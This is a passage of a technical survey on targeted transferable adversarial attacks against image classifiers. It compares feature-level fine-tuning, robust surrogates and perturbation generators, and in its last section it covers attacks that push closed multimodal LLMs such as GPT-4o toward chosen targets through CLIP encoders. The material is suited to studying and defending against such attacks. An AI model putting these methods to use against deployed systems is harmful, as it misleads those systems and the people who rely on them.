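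Feature-space fine-tuning computes a new direction. Zeng and colleagues describe the method and a later version that averages several images. The attacker blanks out random parts of the altered image $x'$ and runs each masked copy through the surrogate. For every copy, they compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features at layer $L$. Averaging these gradients gives an array $\bar\Delta^{t}$ that shows which features raise the target's score, with less influence from any one part of the image. The same calculation on the original image, with the true class, gives $\bar\Delta^{y}$. Fine-tuning then solves

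$$\max_{x''} \; \big(\bar\Delta^{t} - 0.2\,\bar\Delta^{y}\big) \cdot f_L(x'') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This objective is a linear class score at an intermediate layer. FDA trains its auxiliary classifiers to provide a nonlinear version of this score. Here the weights come from backpropagation through the surrogate's later layers, so the attacker needs no labelled data to compute them. However, the weights approximate how those layers respond near one image, so the attacker has to recompute them for every image.

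The averaged version combines the images from successive fine-tuning steps. After five warm-up steps, each image has 0.8 times the weight of the next. The average always stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, because every image in it does. Zeng and colleagues believe that ordinary fine-tuning circles the edge of a region where many networks recognise the target class, and that averaging moves the image towards the middle. Their plots of victim logits around individual images are consistent with this explanation.

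The experiment compared 200 iterations of an ordinary attack with 160 iterations followed by 10 fine-tuning steps, using random target classes. The second attack runs 30 fewer steps, which leaves about that much time for computing the averaged gradients.

| Surrogate → victim, loss | No fine-tuning | Intermediate-level | Feature-space | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 19.0% | 36.2% | 45.3% | 50.7% |
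| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50, logit | 42.6% | 53.2% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121, logit | 70.0% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3, logit | 9.1% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121, logit | 4.1% | 7.9% | 10.2% | 13.2% |

Ten steps of feature-space fine-tuning were enough for cross-entropy to outperform the plain logit loss in transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The intermediate-level attack also improved results for every pair in the table. Liang and colleagues had excluded such methods from their tests, partly because they are hard to apply to targeted attacks and the intermediate-level attack needs a starting image.

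Of the versions in the last two columns, the averaged one also blurs the gradients and masks the image in patches instead of single pixels, so its extra 3 to 5 points may not all come from averaging.

Fine-tuning helps even when the first attack already uses features. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the averaged version of fine-tuning raised the success rate of an attack with self-universality from 72.5% to 77.7%. Zeng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning helps more when the target is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability than when the target is random. The self-universality and feature-mixing results use the target classes supplied with the images, so they don't show how well those methods perform on the hardest targets.

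### Surrogates trained to be slightly robust

An attacker can also leave the attack unchanged and use a surrogate with different features. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates trained on adversarial examples with a very small perturbation budget. A budget of 0.1, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, worked best against convolutional networks. For comparison, a perturbation that changes every value of a 224×224 image by 16/255 has a length of about 24.

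The attacks ran for 300 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes, using momentum, input diversity and translation smoothing. One victim model was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, without ImageNet's labels. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose text encoding is closest to the image's encoding.

| Loss | Surrogate's training budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
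|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 (ordinary) | 40.5% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 78.8% | 59.4% | 50.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 69.9% | 69.3% | 58.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Logit | 0 (ordinary) | 77.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit | 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Logit | 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Cross-entropy with a slightly robust surrogate does at least as well on all five victims as the logit loss with an ordinary surrogate. With the logit loss, the best training budget is 0.1 for the three convolutional networks and 1 for ViT and CLIP. At a budget of 1, cross-entropy overtakes the logit loss on the convolutional networks in the table, so the ranking of the losses also depends on the surrogate.

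Springer and colleagues suggest that too much robust training stops the surrogate from using fragile features that ordinary victims still rely on, so the attack leaves those features unchanged. They also found that attacks on the features just before the output transferred well from slightly robust networks but not from ordinary ones. Early feature-matching attacks such as the Activation Attack may therefore have been limited by the surrogate's features as well as by their loss, although they usually matched earlier layers.

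Robust training is slow because each training step first runs an attack on the batch. If that attack takes $k$ steps, training takes about $k+1$ times as long as usual. Unlike an auxiliary classifier, though, one robust network works for every target class. Springer and colleagues skipped this training by using networks that other researchers had released.

Byun and colleagues tested Clean Feature Mixup with both kinds of ResNet-50, which shows how the two approaches combine. The averages cover the same victim models as in the feature-mixing comparison, and the attacks use the logit loss and 300 iterations.

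| Surrogate | 9 convolutional, no mixing | 9 convolutional, mixing | 5 transformers, no mixing | 5 transformers, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 72.0% | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 61.8% | 77.0% | 29.1% | 50.7% |

On convolutional victim models, mixing alone helps more than robust training alone, and combining them adds less than the sum of their separate gains. On transformers, robust training alone helps more, and combining the two adds 45 points, which exceeds that sum. On ViT, the combination raises the success rate from 0.7% to 29.5%.

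VGG-16 is an exception. Springer and colleagues found that a slightly robust surrogate nearly doubled the success rate on it, but Byun and colleagues found that the rate fell from 65.4% to 59.7% without mixing and from 84.7% to 76.7% with mixing. Zeng and colleagues found a similar fall, from 61.9% to 55.9%, with a surrogate trained at a budget they give as 0.01. All three groups used ResNet-50 and the logit loss. Springer and colleagues' ordinary surrogate reached only 40.0% on VGG-16, more than 20 points below the other two groups' ordinary surrogates, so a weak baseline explains part of the gain they found.

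## Training a generator of perturbations instead

The attacks described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every image, even when the attacker has trained auxiliary classifiers beforehand. A generator moves that work into training. It is a network $G$ that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The attacker adjusts its weights $\theta$ on many images until the surrogate assigns the perturbed ones to the target class:

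$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(x + G_\theta(x),\, y^*)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The surrogate's own weights stay fixed. After training, attacking a new image takes a single forward pass through the generator.

### One generator for each class

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate generator for every target class. The method, TTP, trains each generator with 20 passes through 50,000 random ImageNet photographs to perturb and 1,300 photographs of the target class.

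1. Perturbing: run a batch of photographs through the generator, together with a randomly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copy of each. Blur the results slightly and clip them to the budget.
2. Reading: pass the perturbed images and a batch of target-class photographs through the surrogate.
3. Comparing: measure how far the surrogate's outputs for the two groups differ, and update the generator to reduce the difference.

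Let $p$ be the softmax of the surrogate's output for a perturbed image and $q$ the softmax for a photograph of the target class. The main loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. A second term applies the same divergence to the altered copies. A third compares how similar the images in each group are to one another.

Naseer and colleagues describe TTP as matching distributions in the surrogate's feature space. But when the surrogate was trained with labels, these "features" are its 1,000 class outputs, so the loss is in output space. TTP matches feature vectors only when the surrogate was trained without labels. A generator trained on such a surrogate still outperformed two earlier generators that relied on a surrogate trained with labels.

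They also argue that TTP avoids depending on the surrogate's class boundaries. For a labelled surrogate this is only partly true. Averaged over the photographs of the target class, the second half of the main loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big] = -\sum_j \bar q_j \log p_j + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the surrogate's probabilities for those photographs. This is cross-entropy with a softer label. If the surrogate gives photographs of fire trucks 90% for fire truck and 5% for tow truck on average, the generator aims for that mixture instead of 100% fire truck. It therefore has no reason to push related classes down to zero, which may help for the same reason that a higher temperature helps ordinary cross-entropy.

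The table gives targeted success rates averaged over ten target classes, with a budget of 16/255. GAP and CDA are the two earlier generators, trained with forms of cross-entropy.

| Surrogate → victim | Momentum | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 3.4% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 47.9% | 54.3% | 68.7% |
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% |

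With the first two surrogates, most of the gain over the momentum attack comes from training a generator at all, and the new loss adds 8 to 14 points. With VGG-19, the new method matters more. TTP still reached a 77.5% success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 over 100 classes, so the original ten were not unusually easy. But TTP succeeded less than 1% of the time against a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training.

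Naseer and colleagues also ran TTP on the ten-class test from the first FDA paper. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, they report 21.0% for single-layer FDA, 48.3% for multi-layer FDA, 75.7% for CDA and 84.4% for TTP. CDA beats FDA without using intermediate features, so its advantage can't come from a better description of the target class at some layer. It does better possibly because a generator has to work on thousands of photographs, which makes it less likely to rely on quirks of any one of them. Input diversity is the usual way to get a similar effect for a single image, but FDA ran without it.

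The TTP paper criticises FDA for needing labelled data and a search for the best layers. TTP avoids the search, but it still needs labelled data, because somebody has to know that its 1,300 photographs show the target class. FDA uses about the same number for each class.

### A feature classifier that trains alongside the generator

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, brings auxiliary classifiers back into this family. Its method, TTAA, keeps TTP's main loss on the output and adds a loss at an intermediate layer, where a small network with four convolutional layers estimates the probability that the feature map comes from the target class.

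Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns to accept feature maps of real target-class photographs and reject those of perturbed images, while the generator learns to perturb images so that the classifier accepts them. FDA's classifier stays fixed during the attack, so it can accept features far from those of any real photograph. In TTAA, the classifier can learn to reject such features once the generator starts producing them.

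In theory, this comes closer to matching the distribution of the target class. At a feature map $f$, the best possible classifier would output

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(f)}{p_{\text{target}}(f) + p_{\text{perturbed}}(f)}$$

which equals one half everywhere only when the two distributions agree. A real classifier with four layers and 1,300 photographs gives a rough approximation.

TTAA also blanks out random squares of the perturbation during training, so that the generator spreads the target pattern over the whole image. In an ablation on three surrogate-victim pairs, adding the feature classifier clearly raised the success rate, and blanking out squares raised it further. The ablation did not test a classifier trained in advance, like the ones FDA uses, so it does not show whether training the classifier and generator together is better than training the classifier first.

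TTAA's headline result is 95.1% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, compared with 41.2% for TTP. This result covers only three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. DRA, the best iterative attack in the comparison, reached 87.7% on the same pair. TTAA beat DRA by 6 points from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and by 2 points in the other direction. DRA did far better from VGG-19 to SqueezeNet, with 75.0% against TTAA's 31.7%. TTAA trained for 60 passes over the data, three times as many as in TTP's original recipe.

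### One generator for many classes

Training a generator for each class has the same scaling problem as FDA. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes C-GSP, a single generator that takes the target class as an input. A small network turns the class number into a vector. The generator copies this vector to every position of its feature map of the image and produces the perturbation from the combined map. The loss is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's output and the target class, so training doesn't need class labels for the photographs being perturbed.

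C-GSP limits the perturbation with a smooth function, $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(v)$, where $v$ is the generator's raw output. Clipping gives no gradient for values outside the budget, whereas the gradient of tanh shrinks gradually.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and eight target classes, a single C-GSP generator averaged a 51.1% success rate on six ordinary victim models. Eight separate CDA generators averaged 45.1%, and the logit attack averaged 3.2%. Sharing a generator between a few classes therefore need not lower the success rate.

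Yang and colleagues found that success falls as one generator is shared between more classes, which they attribute to the network's limited capacity. To cover all of ImageNet, they trained 20 generators with 50 classes each. They put similar classes in different groups, judging similarity by the weights in the surrogate's last layer, because generators for closely related classes trained less well and their perturbations transferred less often. With targets from all 1,000 classes, the 20 generators averaged a 29.1% success rate on the same six victim models, against 2.0% for the logit attack.

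The perturbations themselves look like the target class to a classifier. Yang and colleagues stretched the perturbations from Inception-v3 to the full range of pixel values and gave them to other networks without the photographs. Average confidence in the target class was 46% on DenseNet-201 and 35% on ResNet-152. Average confidence was below 1% for perturbations from the momentum attack.

### From a class label to a target image

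C-GSP can target only the classes it was trained on. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) replaces the class label with a photograph of the target class. Its Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA) passes the source image $x$ and the target image $x_t$ through the same encoder. It then uses the target's features to rescale and shift the source's features at each position, and decodes the result into a perturbation.

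The main loss compares the perturbed image with the target image at one intermediate layer of the surrogate:

$$J = 1 - \cos\big(f_L(x'),\, f_L(x_t)\big)$$

A smaller term encourages the same similarity in the generator's own encoder. Neither term uses a class label. The attack failed almost completely without the surrogate's features, while the encoder term usually added less than 3 points.

This is close to the Activation Attack, which also compares feature maps position by position and seldom worked on ImageNet. The generator may work better because it trains on millions of pairs and so learns which changes reliably bring an image closer to a target, which ten steps on one pair can't teach. This seems more likely than the explanation Gonçalves and colleagues give, that the comparison becomes fair because their generator keeps the target image's layout, since the Activation Attack's loss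 also uses that layout.

They trained CD-MTA on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. For comparison, they retrained C-GSP and two generators from 2024 on the same 200 classes. CGNC receives a text encoding of the class name from CLIP, and GAKer receives a target image after the surrogate has processed it. These are the success rates on the unseen classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

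| Generator | Target given as | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | class number | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| CGNC | text encoding | 2.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| GAKer | processed target image | 23.8% | 23.1% | 26.0% |
| CD-MTA | target image | 34.6% | 56.9% | 33.4% |

C-GSP's success rate is near the 0.1% expected from random guessing. CGNC accepts any class name as a target but seldom succeeds with a class it wasn't trained on. Among images that victim models misclassified, CGNC sent 36% to 40% into one of the 200 training classes, compared with 16% to 19% for CD-MTA and about the same for random noise. CGNC seems to have learned patterns for particular classes and to reuse them when given a new target.

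The best layers for CD-MTA in ResNet-50 have feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. They include the 12th block, the best single layer for FDA. Earlier layers, later layers and the logits all gave lower success on unseen classes, so the case for using intermediate features is stronger for a generator that must handle new classes than for one with a fixed list of classes.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, keep the label but encode it spatially, arguing that a one-dimensional code, such as a class number or a text encoding, loses detail. In their examples, the perturbations that C-GSP and CGNC produce for "barometer" lack a pointer and scale markings, and those for "fig" gather at the edges of the image.

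Liu and colleagues' method, 2D-TGAF, feeds the class name to the image generator Stable Diffusion and takes an internal array of 4 channels by 64 by 64 positions. The perturbation generator combines this array with the source image's features. Randomly masking the perturbation during training encourages each part to contain a complete target pattern. They report higher success than earlier generators on ImageNet. Their motivating examples don't establish that details limit transfer. For example, hiding the buttons on a trench coat changed a classifier's output to "lab coat", which shows only that details affect how a photograph is classified. Stable Diffusion can supply an array for almost any class name, but as CGNC shows, a generator that accepts a new class may still be unable to target it.

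### Data leakage in cross-domain tests

Some papers on generators also claim cross-domain attacks, in which the attacker lacks the victim model's training data. Gonçalves and colleagues object that the earlier targeted versions used this data indirectly, which they call data leakage. The photographs to be perturbed came from elsewhere, but the loss relied on a surrogate trained on the victim's data, and some methods also took their target-class photographs from that data.

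The criticism applies to TTP. Naseer and colleagues trained one version on paintings and reached 84.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, slightly more than with photographs. But that version still used an ImageNet surrogate and 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the target class. The result shows that the generator can learn from almost any source images, but it is not evidence about a victim whose training data the attacker has never had. TTAA's cross-domain test also used target-class photographs from ImageNet. The criticism does not apply to ordinary transfer results, because shared data is an open assumption there.

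CD-MTA's test on 800 unseen classes has a milder version of the problem. The generator was not trained on these classes, but the surrogate that guided its training was trained on all 1,000. Tests on seven other datasets avoid this because neither network was trained on them. In these tests, the attacker needs only one photograph of the target class, which is a reasonable assumption for someone who wants to impersonate a known person.

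Success was much lower on these datasets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA reached 8% to 11% on three classifiers of 200 bird species, where random predictions would give 0.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 4.0%, against 1% for random predictions. The ten-class sets give weaker evidence because random predictions would match the target 10% of the time. CD-MTA scored 19.3% on the house numbers of SVHN, 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and only 6.7% on STL-10. CGNC's rates on all three were within half a percentage point of 10%, as expected if the victim's predictions were unrelated to the chosen target.

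### Cost, success and visibility

| | One per class (TTP) | One for many classes (C-GSP) | One for any class (CD-MTA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators for all of ImageNet | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Training photographs | 50,000 of anything, 1,300 per target class | unlabelled | 65,000 from 200 classes |
| Needed for each attack | source image | source image and class number | source image and target image |
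| Success, ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 79.5% | 67.5% | 34.6% |

Zeng and colleagues measured the first two success rates on the same ten classes, for which they trained a C-GSP generator. The third is for CD-MTA's 800 unseen classes, a harder task.

All three attack an image in one pass. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds for C-GSP and 3.9 seconds, about 260 times as long, for 300 iterations of the logit attack on Inception-v3.

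Training offsets much of that saving. By the same timings, one generator pass takes about as long as one attack iteration, or three forward passes through the surrogate. TTP trains on two copies of each of a million source images. Counting the passes through both networks, training for one target class takes the equivalent of about 25 million forward passes through the surrogate. That is roughly ten times the estimate for FDA's five auxiliary classifiers, and the generator requires less total compute than a 300-iteration attack only after about 28,000 images. A shorter run may be enough for some purposes, because TTP outperformed GAP and CDA after a single pass over the data.

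CD-MTA took 72.5 hours to train on one NVIDIA 3090 with VGG-19 as the surrogate. On the same type of card, the logit attack with ResNet-50 takes 1.23 seconds per image, so the training time equals about 210,000 attacks. FDA with classifiers for every class at five layers would break even at about 2.9 million attacks. For an attacker with many different targets, training a generator that can target any class takes far less compute than training FDA's classifiers, but the generator reaches the target less often.

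Gonçalves and colleagues report 205 hours for GAKer and 277 for CGNC on the same 200 classes. These gaps are hard to interpret because CGNC took 19 times as long as CD-MTA for one pass over the same number of image pairs, which may reflect its implementation as much as its design.

Every generator in the table keeps each pixel within 16/255 of the original, but the changes look different. TTP and C-GSP add patterns that resemble the target class, and CD-MTA adds features laid out like those of its target image. Gonçalves and colleagues call their perturbations hardly perceptible, based on a set of example images, but concede that the limit is relatively large. A faint but organised pattern may also be easier to notice than noise of the same size.

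### Generators against the logit attack

A smaller perturbation budget shows how much generators rely on such patterns. Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit attack on ten target classes, using either ResNet-50 alone or a group of four ResNets as the surrogate.

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
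|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16/255 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8/255 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate, halving the perturbation budget removes TTP's lead on both victims. With four surrogates, the logit attack outperforms TTP at both budgets, by more than 20 points at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a generator learns clear target patterns even from one surrogate, so adding surrogates helps it less, and that these patterns need a large perturbation to work.

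Zeng and colleagues found much the same four years later, using the logit attack followed by their averaged fine-tuning. At 16/255, this combination and TTP were within one percentage point of each other on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, but TTP led on Inception-v3, 39.8% to 23.2%. At 8/255, TTP trailed on DenseNet-121, 38.6% to 44.8%, and C-GSP fell from 67.5% to 8.3%.

Both generators might do better at 8/255 if they were trained at that budget, because they could learn patterns that suit it. For TTP, Zeng and colleagues downloaded one published generator per class and apparently used it at both budgets, while the iterative attack optimised each image for the budget being tested.

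Generators have the clearest advantage when the surrogate is weak. The logit attack barely transfers from Inception-v3, whereas C-GSP reached 29.1% over all 1,000 classes. Clean Feature Mixup has since closed that gap without any training, although its 32.9% average was measured on a different set of victim models.

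## When the two models do not share labels

Most tests of targeted transfer use two models trained on the same photographs and classes. An attacker facing a private model may have neither its training data nor its list of classes.

Mismatched labels are a basic problem for output-space losses such as cross-entropy and the logit loss, which need a surrogate output that represents the target class. If the surrogate's classes are finer than the victim's, several outputs fit the target. If they are coarser, one output covers many of the victim's classes. If the surrogate has no such class at all, the attacker can't compute the loss and has to aim at a related class instead. Cross-entropy also lowers the probabilities of the surrogate's other classes, which the victim may lack or count as part of the target.

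An auxiliary classifier needs only labelled photographs, so an attacker could train one for a class the surrogate never learned. The experiments below used auxiliary classifiers trained only for classes the surrogate already had, so they do not test this.

### Three tests with restricted ImageNet sets

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) built three small datasets by grouping ImageNet classes into broad ones such as bird, snake and boat. Sets A and B have 15 broad classes each. They share ten of these classes but no photographs. The "bird" class contains brambling, junco, bulbul, jay and magpie in set A, and house finch, indigo bunting, robin, chickadee and water ouzel in set B. Set C has 20 broad classes.

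Networks trained on A or B correctly classified about 95% of the test photographs from their own set, but only 81% to 88% of the other set's photographs from the shared classes. Even before any attack, networks trained on the two sets therefore learn to recognize birds somewhat differently.

The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. "Full" means all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every attack had a budget of 16/255 and ran for ten iterations.

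| Surrogate's data → victim's data | Momentum | FDA, one layer | FDA, five layers | Five layers plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → B (for comparison) | 21.4% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| A → B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Full → B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| A → Full | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| C → Full | 2.7% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

**No shared photographs.** Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of changing the surrogate's training data. The success rate of the strongest version of FDA fell by a fifth, from 78.5% to 63.1%, while the momentum attack's fell by nearly half. With a victim trained on A, the rates fell by 28% and 41%, respectively. FDA's smaller drops are better evidence for feature-space losses than its lead within any one row, because they compare each attack with itself.

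The output term also helped less. Adding cross-entropy improved single-layer FDA by 8.6 points when both models were trained on B, but by 4.3 points when the surrogate was trained on A.

When the surrogate was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim on a subset grouped into 15 broad classes, five-layer FDA reached 45.5%, and adding cross-entropy lowered this to 36.3%. The drop may come from how Inkawhich and colleagues chose the targets. To target "bird", they picked one of the five ImageNet birds at random, such as robin. Cross-entropy raises the surrogate's score for robin and lowers the scores of its closest rivals, which probably include other birds in the victim's "bird" class. The perturbation may then weaken features that the victim uses to recognize birds.

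The error rates are consistent with this. Adding cross-entropy lowered the victim's error rate from 59.2% to 48.8%, so fewer images left their original class. About three-quarters of the errors still hit the target. Two other output-space losses might avoid the problem, but the experiment included neither. The logit loss doesn't push rival classes down, and an attacker who knows how the victim groups its classes could raise the summed probability of all five bird classes.

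**A surrogate trained on a subset.** In the opposite case, FDA had a success rate of 12.6% and the momentum attack 0.9%. The success criterion is strict, since an attack aimed at "dog" succeeds only if the victim predicts one of the five breeds in the surrogate's set, although ImageNet has more than 100 breeds. With set C, which covers 100 ImageNet classes instead of 73, FDA's success rate nearly doubled and the momentum attack's tripled. Training the surrogate to make more distinctions seems to help both kinds of loss.

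### No class in common

In the first of these tests, the attacker could still find the target class among the surrogate's labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, a 2021 follow-up by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, used surrogates and victims with different classes. The attacker therefore had to use a proxy, a surrogate class that the victim tends to confuse with the target.

To find proxies, they ran ordinary photographs of each surrogate class through the victim and recorded its predictions. If a victim with no lizard class often labels lizards as snakes, "lizard" can serve as the proxy for "snake". The attack then raises the proxy's probability on the surrogate, either at the output or with FDA's auxiliary classifiers at several layers. This relaxes the usual rules of a transfer attack, because the attacker sends the victim some unaltered photographs beforehand. But which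 classes the victim confused depended mainly on the two datasets and hardly on its architecture, and a person might guess most of the pairs.

The researchers made 30 broad classes from ImageNet and divided them in half between surrogate and victim in two ways. In Test 1, both halves contain some kind of dog, cat and vehicle. In Test 2, all the dogs are in the surrogate's half and all the cats and road vehicles are in the victim's, so the halves have less in common. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The first two tests used two surrogates at once and averaged the results over six victims. The third used three surrogates and three victims.

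| Test | Proxy → target | Momentum | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spaniel → terrier or retriever | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| 1 | small vehicle → large vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| 1 | insect → beetle | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| 1 | boat → large vehicle | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | train → large vehicle | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| 2 | fruit → fungus | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Places365 | mountain tent → campsite | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Places365 | geyser → hot spring | 0.1% | 6.6% |

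FDA had a higher targeted success rate than the momentum attack on all 11 pairs in Test 1, nine of the ten in Test 2 and all 20 in the Places365 test. In eight of those 20 pairs, the class appears in both datasets, as carousel and barn do. FDA averaged 44% on these and 26% on the other twelve, compared with 3% and 2% for the momentum attack. A shared class name did not guarantee a high success rate, since the rate for barn was only 21%.

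The researchers chose every pair because the victim often confused the two classes on ordinary photographs, but some pairs almost never worked. When they used boat as the proxy for large vehicle in Test 1, FDA made the victims misclassify 59.9% of the images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, 4.3% of the images would have reached the target, but only 2.1% did. FDA apparently doesn't change the features that make a victim label a photograph of a boat as a large vehicle.

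Success also depends on the starting photograph. With lizard as the proxy for snake, the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs and 32% of clothing photographs.

The baselines in both studies were as weak as in FDA's standard ImageNet tests, with ten steps and no input diversity. The 2021 study cites Zhao and colleagues but does not test their logit loss, so these results don't show how FDA would compare with a well-run output-space attack when labels differ.

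Springer and colleagues' tests on CLIP give some indirect evidence, though they did not include FDA. With an ordinary surrogate, the logit loss usually worked on DenseNet-121 but almost never on CLIP. A more robust surrogate narrowed the gap. A strong output-space loss can therefore fail on a victim trained differently, and the surrogate's features affect how badly it fails.

### An image or a sentence as the target

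CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn images and sentences into vectors that are close together when the two match. These vectors, or embeddings, give the attacker a target without any list of classes. With $f$ for the image encoder and $x_t$ for a target image, the basic loss is

$$J_{\text{global}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x_t)\big)$$

To target a sentence instead, the attacker replaces $f(x_t)$ with the sentence's embedding. The embedding serves as a classifier's weight vector for the target class, and the loss is almost the same as the one Weng and colleagues built from the angle between features and class weights. But the text encoder can produce such a vector for any description, so the attacker doesn't have to train a classifier for each class.

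A multimodal large language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers in words. Many such models use CLIP or a similar encoder, so an openly available encoder can act as the surrogate for a closed model. Target images have worked better than target sentences. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding to AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind, and says that it shaped later work.

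When the target is an image, the loss is the distance to the features of one photograph, as in the Activation Attack, which seldom worked on ImageNet. The encoders now learn to describe images instead of sorting them into 1,000 classes, and the attacks run for hundreds of iterations with random crops and use several surrogates at once. The choice of encoder alone can make a large difference. In tests by Jia and colleagues, AttackVLM succeeded on GPT-4o 39.7% of the time with the largest of three CLIP encoders and 5.3% with the smallest.

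### Matching local features

The global embedding compresses an image into one vector. A vision transformer also produces a vector for every patch, and these vectors keep more local detail. Using them raises the question of which source patch to compare with which target patch. The Activation Attack and Gao and colleagues' statistical losses differed on the same question.

FOA-Attack, the method in the 2025 paper by Jia and colleagues, lets the features decide.

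1. Clustering: group the patch vectors of each image into $n$ clusters and keep only their centres, $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the altered image and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for the target image.
2. Pricing: give each pair of centres a cost of $1 - \cos(u_a, v_b)$.
3. Transport: find weights $\pi_{ab}$ that match the two sets as cheaply as possible, while every centre on both sides carries the same total weight of $1/n$.
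4. Loss: add up the costs of the matched pairs.

$$J_{\text{local}} = \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,\big(1 - \cos(u_a, v_b)\big)$$

This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods between two sets of places at the lowest cost. The full attack adds $J_{\text{local}}$ to $J_{\text{global}}$ with a weight of 0.2.

Euclidean matching compares features at the same position in the two images, and the statistical losses compare summaries of all positions. Transport also ignores position, but it matches individual features. In the earlier example, the source has activations of 1 and 7. If distance is the absolute difference between two activations, the smallest average distance over all matchings is 0 for a target with 7 and 1, and 3 for targets with 4 and 4 or with 5 and 5. Transport therefore gives zero loss for the reordered image and a positive loss for the other two, whereas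 the linear and quadratic kernels each give zero loss for one of those two.

FOA-Attack keeps only part of this advantage. Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, and giving all centres equal weight ignores how many patches each one stands for. The method also smooths the transport plan to make it quick to compute, so expensive pairs keep some weight. If the smoothing were strong enough to make all the weights equal, the loss for vectors of length 1 would become

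$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b}(1 - u_a \cdot v_b) = 1 - \bar u \cdot \bar v$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the centres. The attack would then compare only averages, much like the linear kernel. Optimal transport with smoothing thus lies between matching individual features and matching their means.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that transport can outperform equal weights on the victim model if the correct pairs are closer in cosine distance than the wrong ones by a sufficient margin. With the paper's ten clusters and level of smoothing, the proof requires a margin of at least 0.26, even when its other assumptions hold exactly. The paper does not report whether real images have such a margin.

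The same paper presents a successor, IAU-FOA, which addresses another weakness. Ordinary transport has to match every centre, so a patch of sky must go somewhere even if the target image has no sky. The new version lets a centre carry less weight when its best available match is poor. It computes a confidence for each source centre,

$$r_a = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_b \cos(u_a, v_b)\Big\}$$

and penalises departures from the equal share of weight in proportion to $r_a$.

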